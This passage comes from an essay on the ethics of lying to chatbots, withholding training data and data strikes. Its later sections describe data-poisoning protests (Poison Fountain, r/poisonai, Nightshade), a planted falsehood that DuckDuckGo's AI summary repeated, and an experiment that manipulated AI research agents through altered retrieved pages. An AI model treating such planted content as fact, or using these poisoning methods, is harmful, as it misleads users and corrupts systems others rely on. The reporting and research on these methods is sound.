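Later studies only partly agree with the Zurich results. *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) used a real chatbot and found that people were more honest with humans who showed signs of agency, the ability to act for themselves. But unlike in Zurich, people were as honest on a web form as in a chat with a human. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that humanlike features reduced bad behaviour towards AI, whereas the recorded human voice in Zurich made little difference.

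Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added a risk of getting caught. Participants reported the result of a private random draw for money, and a human or a machine might then check the report and penalise a false one. When participants knew the checking rules, they cheated about equally with the human and the machine. When the rules were unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to be fully honest or to claim the maximum. The rules are usually unclear to chatbot users too, because companies say little about how they check input.

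People may be more honest with a machine when the truth is embarrassing. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer worried less about being judged and were more willing to disclose private information. Other research suggests that distrust of the technology can outweigh this effect in healthcare. Wilkinson's patient has something to gain from a lie, as the people tossing coins did, but no embarrassing secret.

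### Harm to people who rely on the input

One argument against lying to a chatbot starts from the people who later use the chatbot or its records:

1. Other people rely on the chatbot's later answers, or on records of what users told it.
2. False input can make those answers or records worse.
3. It is wrong to expose people to harm without a good enough reason.

Wilkinson mainly discusses the harm a lie does to the person who hears it, and says this will often not apply to a chatbot. He doesn't discuss training, through which a lie can reach people who never saw the conversation.

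One false vote barely changes a chatbot's answers, but it can still mislead people because a popular chatbot answers so many of them. Suppose 1,000 parents vote on two answers about baby food, with 700 choosing B, the correct one, and 300 choosing A, which says an opened jar keeps for two weeks. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the ideal RLHF formula makes the trained chatbot give A to 209 parents in a million. If one parent who knows that B is right votes for A instead, the chatbot gives A to 219 parents in a million, ten more than before.

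The true effect could be zero if a company's filters remove the vote, or much larger if few people have rated the question. The calculation shows that a tiny change in a model can still matter to someone. It also suggests that a modest reason, such as protecting one's privacy, usually outweighs the expected harm.

If nobody stores the input, trains on it or acts on it, this argument gives no reason not to lie. But in the hospital, staff act on the patient's answer straight away.

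### Taking someone else's place

Wilkinson thinks fairness is potentially the most important reason not to lie to a chatbot. Suppose a hospital has five early appointments and ten patients whose symptoms have really worsened, and it draws lots among everyone who answers yes. Each of the ten has a 50 per cent chance. If Wilkinson's patient also answers yes, eleven people share the five places and everyone's chance is about 45 per cent. Her gain of about 45 percentage points equals the combined loss of the other ten.

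This argument holds that her lie is wrong because it takes a scarce benefit from people with a better claim to it, and taking it by deception is unfair. The argument doesn't depend on whether the chatbot has a mind or whether anyone trains on the conversation, so the same lie on a paper form would be just as wrong.

When other patients exaggerate, they hurt those whose symptoms have become worse. If 90 patients with unchanged symptoms all answered yes, the ten who had become worse would each have a 5 per cent chance of an early appointment instead of 50. A patient with unchanged symptoms might object that honesty puts her at a disadvantage when others lie, but their lies take nothing from her, because she had no claim to an early appointment.

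The objection is stronger when it comes from one of the ten. If the hospital discounts patients' answers because it assumes that everyone exaggerates, a patient in real pain may have to overstate it to get the place she should have had. Her answer is still false, but it doesn't give her an unfair advantage.

Wilkinson adds that a lie can amount to fraud if it brings an unfair or unlawful gain, for example in an insurance application. Fairness matters much less in most conversations with a general chatbot, where a parent asking about baby food, for instance, isn't competing with anyone for the answer.

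### Deceiving the people behind the machine

Even if a chatbot has no beliefs, a user can lie through it to the people who run it. If a patient gives a chatbot a false answer, knowing that a nurse will read it and intending the nurse to believe it, she is lying to the nurse. Wilkinson notes that deceiving a person can wrong them even without harming them, because it fails to respect their ability to reason or uses them as a means to an end. He doubts that this reasoning applies to a chatbot, but it clearly applies to the nurse.

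In many conversations, no one will read what the user types. Staff still rely on vote totals, and a manager who sees that 80 per cent of users approved of answer A forms a belief from votes she never read individually. One false vote misleads her very little. A user who expects only software to process the vote isn't trying to mislead her, so the main objection to the false vote is the harm it may do.

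Lies can also make it harder for other people to be believed. Wilkinson says this often won't apply to lies told to chatbots, and that a lie damages the liar's own credibility only if other people see the record. At a hospital, staff do see the record, and if they find that half the patients who reported worse symptoms hadn't got worse, they have reason to doubt the next patient, who may be telling the truth.

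A company may also ask for things it doesn't need to know. It then has a weak claim to an answer, but that is usually a better reason to refuse than to make something up.

### The liar's own character

Honesty is partly a habit, and Wilkinson thinks practising it makes lying less tempting. If so, a person who lies freely to chatbots may start to lie more readily to people. He adds that an honest character may be good in itself.

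But people can follow different rules in different settings. A poker player can bluff every Friday without becoming less honest at work. Wilkinson accepts that people may come to apply different standards to chatbots, and that lying to one may not always be wrong. He worries that it could make people less honest in the rest of their lives, but offers no evidence that it does.

The experiments on cheating don't supply that evidence, because they didn't follow participants into later dealings with people. Likely cheats preferred the web form, which suggests that dishonest people choose machines, but not that machines make people dishonest. The comparison with poker also has a weakness, because poker players all know that bluffing is part of the game, whereas the patient answers the chatbot in the same words she would use to a nurse. Her habits with chatbots and with people may therefore be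 harder to keep apart.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that lying breaches a duty to oneself, regardless of what the liar does later. He holds that people's ability to communicate exists to express their thoughts, so anyone who deliberately says the opposite of what they think misuses it and throws away their own dignity. Kant counts even lies that people tell themselves as breaches of this duty, so on his view it may not matter much that a chatbot has no mind to deceive.

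Many people will reject Kant's premise that speech has a purpose every speaker must respect. It seems to rule out harmless uses of language, such as fiction or a trick question that tests a chatbot. A Kantian can reply that novelists and testers don't present their words as what they believe. A patient who lies to a hospital's chatbot does, and her lie works only if the hospital takes it as true. This reply allows for fiction and testing, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks lying is wrong only because of its effects on others.

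### Whether a lie can wrong the model

Some people think AI systems may be owed honesty. For a user's lie to wrong a model, the model would have to be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. The lie would also have to deceive the model in a way that harmed it or failed to respect it.

Wilkinson doubts that anyone can deceive or wrong a chatbot, because he thinks chatbots have no mind or ability to reason. Anthropic is less certain. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. The headline of *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) highlighted the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status.

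Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" in the constitution. People usually judge whether another being can feel by how closely it resembles them in body and behaviour, and Claude's mix of similarities and differences is unlike that of any animal. Anthropic says it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to weigh this against the need to test the model in invented situations that would be too dangerous to set up for real. Here Anthropic is describing its own conduct as the company that trains Claude and controls much of what it learns about its situation, rather than setting rules for users.

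*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* reports that some critics of Anthropic's position find the concern absurd, while others think a company that takes it seriously should do far more.

Lukas Finnveden's proposals in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025) have a mainly practical purpose. He expects that companies may one day want to bargain with AI systems whose goals differ from their own, for example by paying a model to reveal what it wants. A model has little reason to trust such an offer if developers routinely test it with made-up ones. Finnveden therefore suggests that companies never fake these offers, that they reserve a special string of text for messages they guarantee to be honest, and that they compensate models that suffer as a result of helping them. He mentions moral patienthood as a further reason, but thinks that deceiving models in safety tests can be acceptable.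 Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns his ideas into a policy companies could adopt, which includes filtering the special text out of users' messages.

Finnveden wants companies to teach models that users aren't always trustworthy, so that users' lies don't deceive them. He doesn't ask users to stop lying. If the teaching works, a user's lie won't mislead even a model that is a moral patient.

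A cautious user could still reason that honesty usually requires giving up nothing, so even a small chance of wronging the model is reason enough to be honest. That seems fair when the user has no reason to lie, but such a small chance can't outweigh much. Most lies to a chatbot also wouldn't affect any interest the model might have. Ratings are even further removed from the model, because they go to the company and the model doesn't normally read them. Training on false ratings could make a later version of the model more sycophantic, which would be bad for its users, but it is hard to say whether it would also be bad for the model.

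### A false age, a false symptom and a false thumbs-up

Suppose a 52-year-old man asks a chatbot for recipes and says he is 35, to make the conversation harder to trace to him. He takes nothing from anyone, and nobody relies on his age. The arguments about character and about deceiving the company give at most a weak reason against the lie, and his privacy seems to outweigh it. It makes little difference if the company trains the model on the conversation, since a false age doesn't teach the model anything wrong about cooking.

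He could protect himself just as well by not mentioning his age, though it may not be the detail most worth hiding. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of how to design a health chatbot for ethnic minorities, participants were generally willing to give their age but uneasy about giving a name or phone number.

The false age matters more if he asks about a medicine whose dose depends on age. The main danger is then to himself, whether or not the company trains on the chat. But if it does, and he has later written that the dose worked well, the model learns to associate that result with a man of 35.

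Wilkinson's patient acts wrongly whether or not anyone trains on her answer. She reduces other patients' chance of an early appointment and leads the staff to act on a false report. Training could make the harm worse. If the hospital used patients' answers and later examinations to train a system that predicts who needs surgery soon, her claim that she had become worse would be paired with an examination that found no change. With enough cases like hers, the system might give less weight to the same claim from someone who really had become worse.

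Suppose a parent knows that answer A is false but gives it a thumbs-up because the chatbot has been friendly and patient. If the company ignored the ratings, her click would be little more than good manners. Kant asked whether ending a letter with "your obedient servant" is a lie, and observed that the phrase deceives nobody. He also asked whether a reader may tell an author what the author wants to hear when asked for an opinion of the book, and left that question open. A company that asks for ratings to improve its chatbot is more like the author, because it wants to know what the parent thinks.

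If the company trains on ratings, the parent's polite thumbs-up encourages the chatbot to tell other parents to keep baby food for two weeks. Whether she does wrong by giving it therefore depends mostly on whether it is used for training. Opting out in the settings may not prevent that, because pressing the thumb can override her choice. The wrong is small, since her rating will probably have little effect, but she has almost no justification for it, because no person will feel slighted if she doesn't press the button. If she is grateful, she can type "thank you" and close the window without rating the answer.

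## Whether people may withhold truthful answers

A parent who types "thank you" and closes the window without rating answer A has not lied to anyone, but she has withheld a correction from the company, and other parents may keep seeing the two-week figure. Unlike a misleading omission, staying silent or opting out of training normally deceives nobody. If either is wrong, it must be because people owe the company or other users a contribution.

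### The case for a duty to contribute

Honest corrections help later users, sometimes by pointing out errors that neither the chatbot nor an AI judge can find. A correction may take a minute to write and save many people from a mistake, which is a reason to write it. But giving blood and improving a Wikipedia article also help strangers with little effort, and few people think it is always wrong to do neither.

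A second argument appeals to fairness. The chatbot answers the parent well partly because other people rated and corrected it. In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit from a joint effort owe a share of the work. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the case of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. He thought that enjoying the broadcasts doesn't oblige a resident to take a turn.

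Fairness seems to give a chatbot user only a weak reason to contribute. She chose to use the chatbot, unlike Nozick's resident, who hears the broadcasts whether he wants them or not, but she never agreed to a scheme of mutual help. A company runs the chatbot for profit and sets the terms, and she follows those terms when she turns off training with the switch the company provides.

The case for giving feedback is much stronger when someone notices a specific dangerous error. A parent who knows that answer A could make a baby ill, and can mark it down in seconds, is much like a passer-by who notices that a warning sign has fallen over. She can't be sure the company will act on her correction, but the possible harm is serious and trying takes little effort.

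### Whether one person makes a difference

Withholding a truthful answer can do a very small amount of harm, although people who opt out often say that their own data makes no difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 parents who split 700 to 300 for B, one false vote led the chatbot to give A to ten more parents in a million. If the same parent stays silent instead, about three more in a million get A, so silence does about a third as much harm as the false vote.

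Derek Parfit discussed such tiny effects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for an equally large number of thirsty, wounded men. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop, which he would hardly notice. Parfit thought they should still pour, because together they relieve a great deal of suffering. His argument counters the claim that nobody will notice, but if giving up the pint also meant giving up one's privacy, the extra drop might not be worth it.

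The claim that one person makes no difference is least plausible when few people know the answer. Suppose three parents rate an answer about rabbit purée, and two of them rate it correctly. If one of those two had opted out, the votes would be split evenly and would not train the reward model to favor the truth.

Expert knowledge at work can be just as scarce. Sarah O'Connor gives an example in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The investment firm Bridgewater found that general models picked out the news relevant to its decisions only about half the time, and that better prompts didn't help. A smaller model that the firm fine-tuned with its own experts and data was right about 85 per cent of the time.

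The effect of a person's ratings has to be judged by the same standard whether it is a benefit or a harm. Someone who says her ratings are too few to help other parents can't also say that they speed up AI development.

### Reasons to hold back

Privacy is a good reason to withhold a conversation, especially since pressing a feedback button can send the whole chat even if the user has opted out. It is a weaker reason to withhold the correction itself, because the parent can ask the plain question again in a new chat and, if the chatbot repeats its mistake, mark the answer down there. With ChatGPT or Claude, the company then gets a short exchange about a jar instead of a long one about her baby. This works less well with Gemini, since Google may collect the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback.

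Lack of consent is another common complaint. According to The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag ‘broad’ scraping permissions for AI training*, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI train on public posts without asking the people who wrote them. Meta says that website owners can use robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated programs should not visit, but someone who posts on another company's site doesn't control that file. A person whose posts a company took without asking owes the company no favours. But other parents took nothing from her, so she still has a reason to warn them.

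Some people object to working for nothing. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes liking, clicking, rating and posting as "data labor", and cites economists who think companies should pay for it. A company could reply that free users provide data in exchange for the service, but subscribers have already paid, and OpenAI trains on the chats of Plus and Pro subscribers by default too. The objection seems right as far as the company is concerned, since nobody owes a business unpaid work, but much of the benefit of a correction goes to other users.

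Finally, someone may not want to help companies build more capable AI. A correction about baby food probably doesn't help them much, but an expert's demonstration of how to do a skilled job might. A person can also refuse on principle, as a pacifist may turn down a job in an arms factory knowing that someone else will take it. That is a respectable reason not to take part, even though a single refusal almost certainly won't slow AI development.

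Together, these arguments support a limited duty to supply training data, not a general one. A person who happens to see a dangerous error, knows the right answer and can report it with little effort or risk should normally do so. The question is harder when people could lose their jobs, because reporting the error may then do them serious harm.

### Who is left in the data

If half of the 1,000 parents opted out at random, about 350 votes for B and 150 for A would remain, still a 70–30 split. But people don't opt out at random. Suppose half of the parents who know that B is right opt out, perhaps because they read more about technology, and only a tenth of those who believe A do. B then has 350 votes and A has 270. With β = 0.1, the chatbot gives A about 7 per cent of the time, up from 0.02 per cent. If just over 61 per cent of the informed parents opted out, A would get more votes than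 B.

An experiment on survey workers suggests that people who understand AI training are more likely to withhold their answers. The experiment comes from *Labor as Capital*, a working paper by the economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, which is summarised in the March 2026 version of the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Among people who had watched a video about how AI systems learn from workers' data, 41 per cent refused to share their answers for $10, compared with 25 per cent of those who hadn't. If a company made the same offer to equal numbers from each group, people who had seen the video would make up only 44 per cent of those in its data.

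Access to opt-outs also varies, since Meta offers them only in some regions. A group that withholds more than others loses influence over what the chatbot treats as normal, so people who share its customs or needs may get worse answers.

None of this obliges people who opt out to come back. A company that knows which groups are missing can pay people from those groups to rate answers, or give more weight to ratings from the few who remain. But a user who opts out still affects the model.

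### Data strikes

People can also withhold data as a group. Vincent and colleagues define a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that an organisation has less of it to train and run its technology. Strikers might leave a platform, block its trackers, or keep shopping at Amazon but stop writing reviews. On Reddit, moderators have disabled their communities in protest.

Strikers who delete old data need more help from the law, because deletion achieves little if the company keeps a model already trained on the data. Vincent and colleagues call keeping such a model data laundering. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

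A small strike against a large company will probably fail because of diminishing returns. After the first few million examples, each further million improves a model less, so losing a million does little damage. Vincent and colleagues don't say how many people must join before quality falls noticeably. They do cite an estimate that if about 20 per cent of a system's users gave their data to a competitor, the competitor could reach around 80 per cent of the best performance it could get with everyone's data.

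A simple curve that fits this estimate gives a rough idea of what a strike could do:

quality = (1 − s)^0.139

Here s is the share of users who withhold their data, and quality is 1 when nobody does.

| Share of users who strike | Loss of quality |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% |

Nobody has measured these losses in a chatbot. The curve also treats all users as interchangeable. Strikers can do more damage by choosing a target, such as withholding ratings of a single film genre, or by recruiting a system's most active users. A thousand paediatric nurses who stopped correcting answers about infant feeding would do more damage than a thousand random users.

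The nurses in that example may want better pay or privacy from the company, but parents would get the worse answers. Vincent and colleagues recognise that damaging a technology is undesirable when it helps people, and they expect a strike to affect its own participants most. They think strikes against shared resources such as Wikipedia would usually do more harm than good, because everyone depends on those resources.

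As an alternative, they propose "conscious data contribution", giving data to a competitor whose conduct one prefers. The nurses could correct a rival's chatbot and leave the first company's alone. Diminishing returns then help the nurses, because a small rival gains a lot from a little data. Even with a better model, the rival may be unable to compete if it lacks money or if users find it hard to switch.

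More people may be interested in protesting than take part. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, half of the respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's products as a protest, and 30 per cent were already doing so. The survey predated ChatGPT and concerned technology companies in general.

### Workers who train their replacements

An employee who supplies honest demonstrations may help to build a system that takes over her job. The 2026 version of *Labor as Capital* tested whether knowing this makes people hold back. Its 971 participants came from Prolific, where many people earn money by answering surveys. A random half watched a video explaining that AI systems can learn from records of how people work, including their answers to this survey. The others watched a similar video without that information. The refusal rate was 41 per cent among those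 who saw the explanation and 25 per cent among the others. This is good evidence that the explanation changed behaviour, because refusing cost people a real $10. Those who saw the explanation were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their usual pay.

The choice concerned survey answers, which reveal less about a person's skill than a record of her main job would. An earlier draft, *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), also found a gap between what people said about their jobs and what they did. Among its 1,039 participants, the video raised an index of reported unwillingness to document their work or accept extra monitoring by 35 per cent. But when the researchers asked to use their survey answers for developing AI, nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3 per cent. This request came without the $10 payment, so the result isn't directly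 comparable with the later version's.

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model of two periods. What workers reveal in the first trains an AI system that the firm can use in the second. In simplified notation, a worker's later wage is:

wage = γ × max(0, θ − α)

θ is what she can produce, α is what the firm could produce with the AI system if she left, and γ is the share she can bargain for. Suppose θ is 100 and γ is one half. Without AI she earns 50. If the records allow the firm to produce 40 without her, she earns 30, although she is as productive as before. If α reaches 100, she earns nothing.

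A worker whose records could be used to train AI has a reason to hide what she knows, even if hiding it takes effort and makes her less productive now. When many workers do this, everyone can end up worse off, including the firm. The firm might then do better by promising not to train AI on its workers' records.

The model also helps to explain why withholding often fails when workers do it individually. If two workers know the same things, the firm can learn from either, and neither can charge much for her knowledge. About 70 per cent of the participants who were asked wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, that right can leave workers worse off than if the AI didn't exist, because each sale weakens the other workers' position. Workers who bargain as a group can secure a share of the gains, because the firm gets nobody's data if talks fail. The model leaves out disagreements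 within the group, which real unions can't avoid.

### Paying for cooperation

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a worker who can cooperate with an AI's training, shirk, or obstruct. A worker who shirks produces nothing, while one who obstructs does her job but leaves the system little to learn from, for example by dealing with customers on channels that nobody records.

Employers commonly deter shirking by making a job worth keeping. Let V be the value of keeping the job over losing it, c the yearly cost of making an effort, and λ the rate at which the employer catches shirkers. A worker makes the effort if λV is at least c, so the job must be worth at least c/λ to her. If her effort also trains an AI system that ends her job at rate τ, working hard puts the job at risk too, and it has to be worth more:

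V = c / (λ − τ)

Suppose a year's effort costs her the equivalent of $20,000 and the employer catches a shirker after six months on average, so λ is 2 a year. Without AI, the job must be worth $10,000 more to her than losing it. If training the AI would take a year on average, the job must be worth $20,000 more. A worker hired to train her replacement is then better off than she would have been without the AI.

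She may still obstruct the training if it would end her job before her employer would catch her. A firm that pays only wages may therefore have to train the system more slowly. Gans and Landry show that a bonus paid on completion solves both problems if it equals what the job was worth without AI. In the example, the firm would pay her $10,000 when the system could do her job, so she would have no reason to delay it. But she has to trust the promise, and the firm could save money by denying that her cooperation completed the system.

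The result depends on the firm knowing, when it sets pay, that the worker will train an AI system. A worker already in the job when the firm starts recording her may get no raise or bonus. Her complaint then goes beyond fear of change, because the employer is asking for something valuable that it hasn't paid for. A worker who has accepted a fair completion bonus has a much weaker case for withholding truthful answers.

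In a 2026 survey that Gans and Landry cite, 91 per cent of full-time US workers named at least one action they could take to limit what their employer records. The most common were speaking off the record and writing less detailed documentation, neither of which involves a falsehood. In their theory, Cullen and colleagues also count contaminating data as a way of withholding, but planting errors means giving false input, which needs a separate justification.

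### Withholding from colleagues

A widely repeated figure about AI and secrecy at work comes from the consultancy Adaptavist's survey of 4,000 knowledge workers in the UK, the US, Germany and Canada. According to Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025), 35 per cent were guarding knowledge to protect their job security, and 38 per cent were reluctant to train others in their own areas of strength. These workers were withholding knowledge from colleagues, and the survey doesn't show how many withheld anything from an AI system.

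Black Enterprise's *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (2026) attributes the 35 per cent to fear of replacement by AI. Workplace Journal attributes that figure only to the broader motive of job security, and reports that about 20 per cent of workers felt stress about AI replacing them. People guarded knowledge from their colleagues long before chatbots. Black Enterprise also describes a study that surveyed 348 knowledge workers three times. Working with AI made them feel less secure in their jobs, and that insecurity contributed to their hiding knowledge. The study links AI to secrecy more directly than the 35 per cent figure does, though still through workers' feelings about their jobs.

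Withholding information from colleagues is morally very different from withholding it from a company that trains a model. A nurse who doesn't tell the next shift about a patient's allergy endangers the patient and betrays the trust of people who rely on her. If she declines to let a company train a model on recordings of her shifts, the next nurse still learns about the allergy. In practice, though, the same document often both informs colleagues and trains a model. A worker who leaves details out of her notes to keep them from an AI system also withholds them from her colleagues.

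Financial Express' *Chinese employees using AI to get their colleagues fired* reports stories from social media about workers in China who build AI agents, such as one called "colleague.skill", to do a co-worker's tasks and show managers that the person is dispensable. A developer responded with "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites a worker's documents to read clearly and professionally but omit the most important details. Distillation here means extracting a person's skill into an AI system. The stories are anecdotes and don't establish how many people use either tool.

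The tool makes an incomplete document look complete. It is easy to sympathise with someone whose colleague is trying to get her dismissed, but if her manager asked for full instructions and she presents the edited version as complete, she deceives him by omission. The next person to follow the instructions may make a serious mistake without knowing that anything is missing. She could protect herself without deceiving anyone by refusing to write the document or by marking it as a summary.

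### Meta's tracking programme

In April 2026, Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on US employees' work laptops. Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US* reports that the software recorded clicks, keystrokes, mouse movements and occasional screenshots in selected applications, including Gmail. Meta said that AI agents meant to operate computers needed real examples of how people use them. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that they couldn't opt out on company laptops.

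Meta was also about to cut roughly 10 per cent of its workforce, and several employees believed that the recordings would train their replacements. Some put up flyers in meeting rooms and bathrooms, while others quietly delayed installing the software. In a petition quoted in Futurism's *Meta Employee Attacks Zuckerberg for Collecting Every Employee Keystroke*, employees objected to companies "nonconsensually extracting their data" for AI training. They also worried about passwords, immigration forms and card details on their screens.

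After weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption, according to a memo described in Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. More than 1,500 had signed the petition by then. The number eventually passed 1,800, or about 2 per cent of Meta's workforce before the cuts, according to Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’*. The protesters called the concessions insufficient.

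Then employees learned that the whole company could access sensitive data from the programme, including private conversations. Bosworth had earlier described it as tightly controlled. Meta paused the programme on 22 June (Washenko, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, 2026) and said it would be optional if it returned. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) attributes the suspension to both the protests and the leak.

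William Fitzgerald, founder of The Worker Agency, called the outcome "a historic win" for the employees. They probably deserve credit for the pauses and exemptions, which Meta introduced in response to their complaints. It is less clear that they stopped the programme, since Meta shut it down within hours of the leak report, and the leak bore out their worries about privacy. Most of the known pressure on Meta came from open protest, and the programme did not end because employees withheld data, as strikers would try to do.

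### What a contract adds

A contractor who takes money to write or rate answers has agreed to do so honestly. If the task calls for a complete answer about baby food and, to keep her expertise scarce, she leaves out a warning about the spoon, she withholds something the client has paid for. She can still turn down a task openly or leave the job. Her contract covers the questions the client asks, so she needn't volunteer everything else she knows about infants.

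Most employees agreed to do their jobs before anyone thought of training AI on how they do them. Cullen and colleagues note that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over data from their work, and that employers own the copyright in what employees produce on the job. In a 2024 OECD survey, three quarters of US firms said they collected data through monitoring, and 90 per cent of those said workers couldn't opt out.

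Legal ownership doesn't settle what an employee agreed to. Copyright law was written with reports and designs in mind, and it would be odd to read an old employment contract as a promise to train a machine with one's keystrokes. Workers are divided on whether employers have a right to such recordings. In the control group of the 2025 experiment, 37 per cent moderately supported that right, 36 per cent were neutral and 14 per cent disagreed. The video nearly doubled the share who strongly disagreed, from about 6 to 11 per cent.

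An employee therefore seems free to object to new recording, ask for an exemption or bargain over the terms. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Ignoring notices to install the software, as some people at Meta did, is harder to reconcile with an employment contract, but it isn't deceptive unless the employee claims to have installed it.

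An engineer isn't free to withhold information just because that improves her bargaining position. If she knows that a valve sticks in cold weather, she has to tell whoever operates it. If an AI system operates it, the system needs the information too, even if that makes her easier to replace.

### Knowledge that should stay out of training

Suppose an AI company asks a virologist to write a demonstration explaining how to make a virus spread more easily. She could answer truthfully, but she refuses. Her refusal seems plainly right, and the usual arguments for contributing support it. Concern for later users is a reason to give truthful answers that protect them, so it is also a reason to withhold an answer that could help someone kill them.

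The claim that one person makes no difference is also weakest in her case, because few people could write that answer. She can refuse without deceiving anyone, by telling the company that she won't answer.

Developers sometimes withhold truthful text from their own models for the same reason. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons, from the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Safety training added after pretraining was far easier to undo.

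Even after filtering, however, the models could use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it might when a chatbot searches the web. A virologist who refuses to write the demonstration but posts the same method on a public web page may therefore achieve little.

People can also call information hazardous when they have their own reasons for hiding it. A drug company might say that reports of a side effect are dangerous because they would alarm patients, even though patients need them to decide whether to take the drug. The virologist's refusal is different because few people have a legitimate use for the method, and those who do can get it from colleagues who know who they are and why they want it. Withholding the figure for baby food can't be justified this way, since nearly everyone who asks needs it and nobody can do much harm with it.

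## False data as protest

Several groups now protest AI training by planting falsehoods in their data rather than just withholding it. Some want companies to stop using art and web pages without permission. Others think AI threatens humanity and want to damage the models.

### The campaigns and their aims

Poison Fountain started in January 2026. The project gives website owners a nearly endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Futurism, which cites a report in The Register. The owners hide the code in their sites so that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, will collect it as training data. The organisers say they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They are targeting AI in general rather than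 any one company. An anonymous member told The Register that the people involved work for major US AI companies, but there is no other evidence for this.

A Reddit community for the project hopes to feed crawlers a terabyte of false data a day by the end of 2026, according to a blog post on bubbles.town. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 250 billion tokens a day. In 40 days it would total ten trillion, comparable in size to a whole pretraining dataset. Far less would reach any model, because companies choose which pages to keep. Futurism wrote that it was unclear how many website owners would take part and how easily companies could filter out the false data. The project's effect on models remains unknown.

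A separate Reddit group, r/poisonai, also dates from January. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison and puts its following at 46,000 in August. Members post absurd stories and describe the group as the world's best source of accurate information. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes one headline saying that US regulators ruled a vanilla soy latte is legally a three bean soup. The group wants AI systems to repeat such stories to show how readily they present falsehoods as fact. But Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, said in Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* that the users were simply trolling.

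Artists have a narrower aim, which is to stop companies from training image generators on their work without permission. Many of them use Nightshade, a tool that alters an image before they post it. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the altered image looks almost the same to people but is harder for an AI system to learn from. TechRadar gives no measurements of how well the tool works against commercial models.

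### The rabies story

In June 2026, members of r/poisonai posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after Vice President JD Vance bit him. They gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news, and the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an answer from its AI summary tool, Search Assist, stating that Trump had died on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool and corrected the result.

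This is the clearest effect any of the campaigns has had, but it probably had nothing to do with training. Search Assist cited web pages, which suggests it looked the story up when a user asked. There is no sign that any model learned the falsehood, though AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" it.

Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech experiment on AI research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers altered pages only after the agents had retrieved them, so they put no false text on the live web. About 13 words promoting a fictional product were enough for it to appear in 38 to 51 per cent of responses, and repeating the message across several sources raised the share to as much as 62 per cent. These figures leave out cases where an agent never finds the altered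 page.

The members of r/poisonai could fairly say that nobody who read their posts would have believed them, but DuckDuckGo users got the story as a search answer that cited news sites. Some users may still have guessed that something was wrong, because the answer also repeated some invented details about the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

People with much worse aims use the same technique. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group's methods are functionally similar to what brands do to get AI systems to mention them. Łabuz cited NewsGuard research showing that, around the start of 2025, popular chatbots repeated claims from a Russian disinformation network called Pravda in up to 33 per cent of cases.

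A company's defences against Pravda may also block protesters. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) warns that such defences can suppress dissent and hinder people who investigate AI systems. Reddit has so far taken no action against r/poisonai because it considers the group "clearly satire".

### The case for civil disobedience

In the April 2026 Stuff essay *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?*, Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University argue that data poisoning may be justified if AI companies, with the state's approval, damage people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work or education. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to move to the back of a bus, and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

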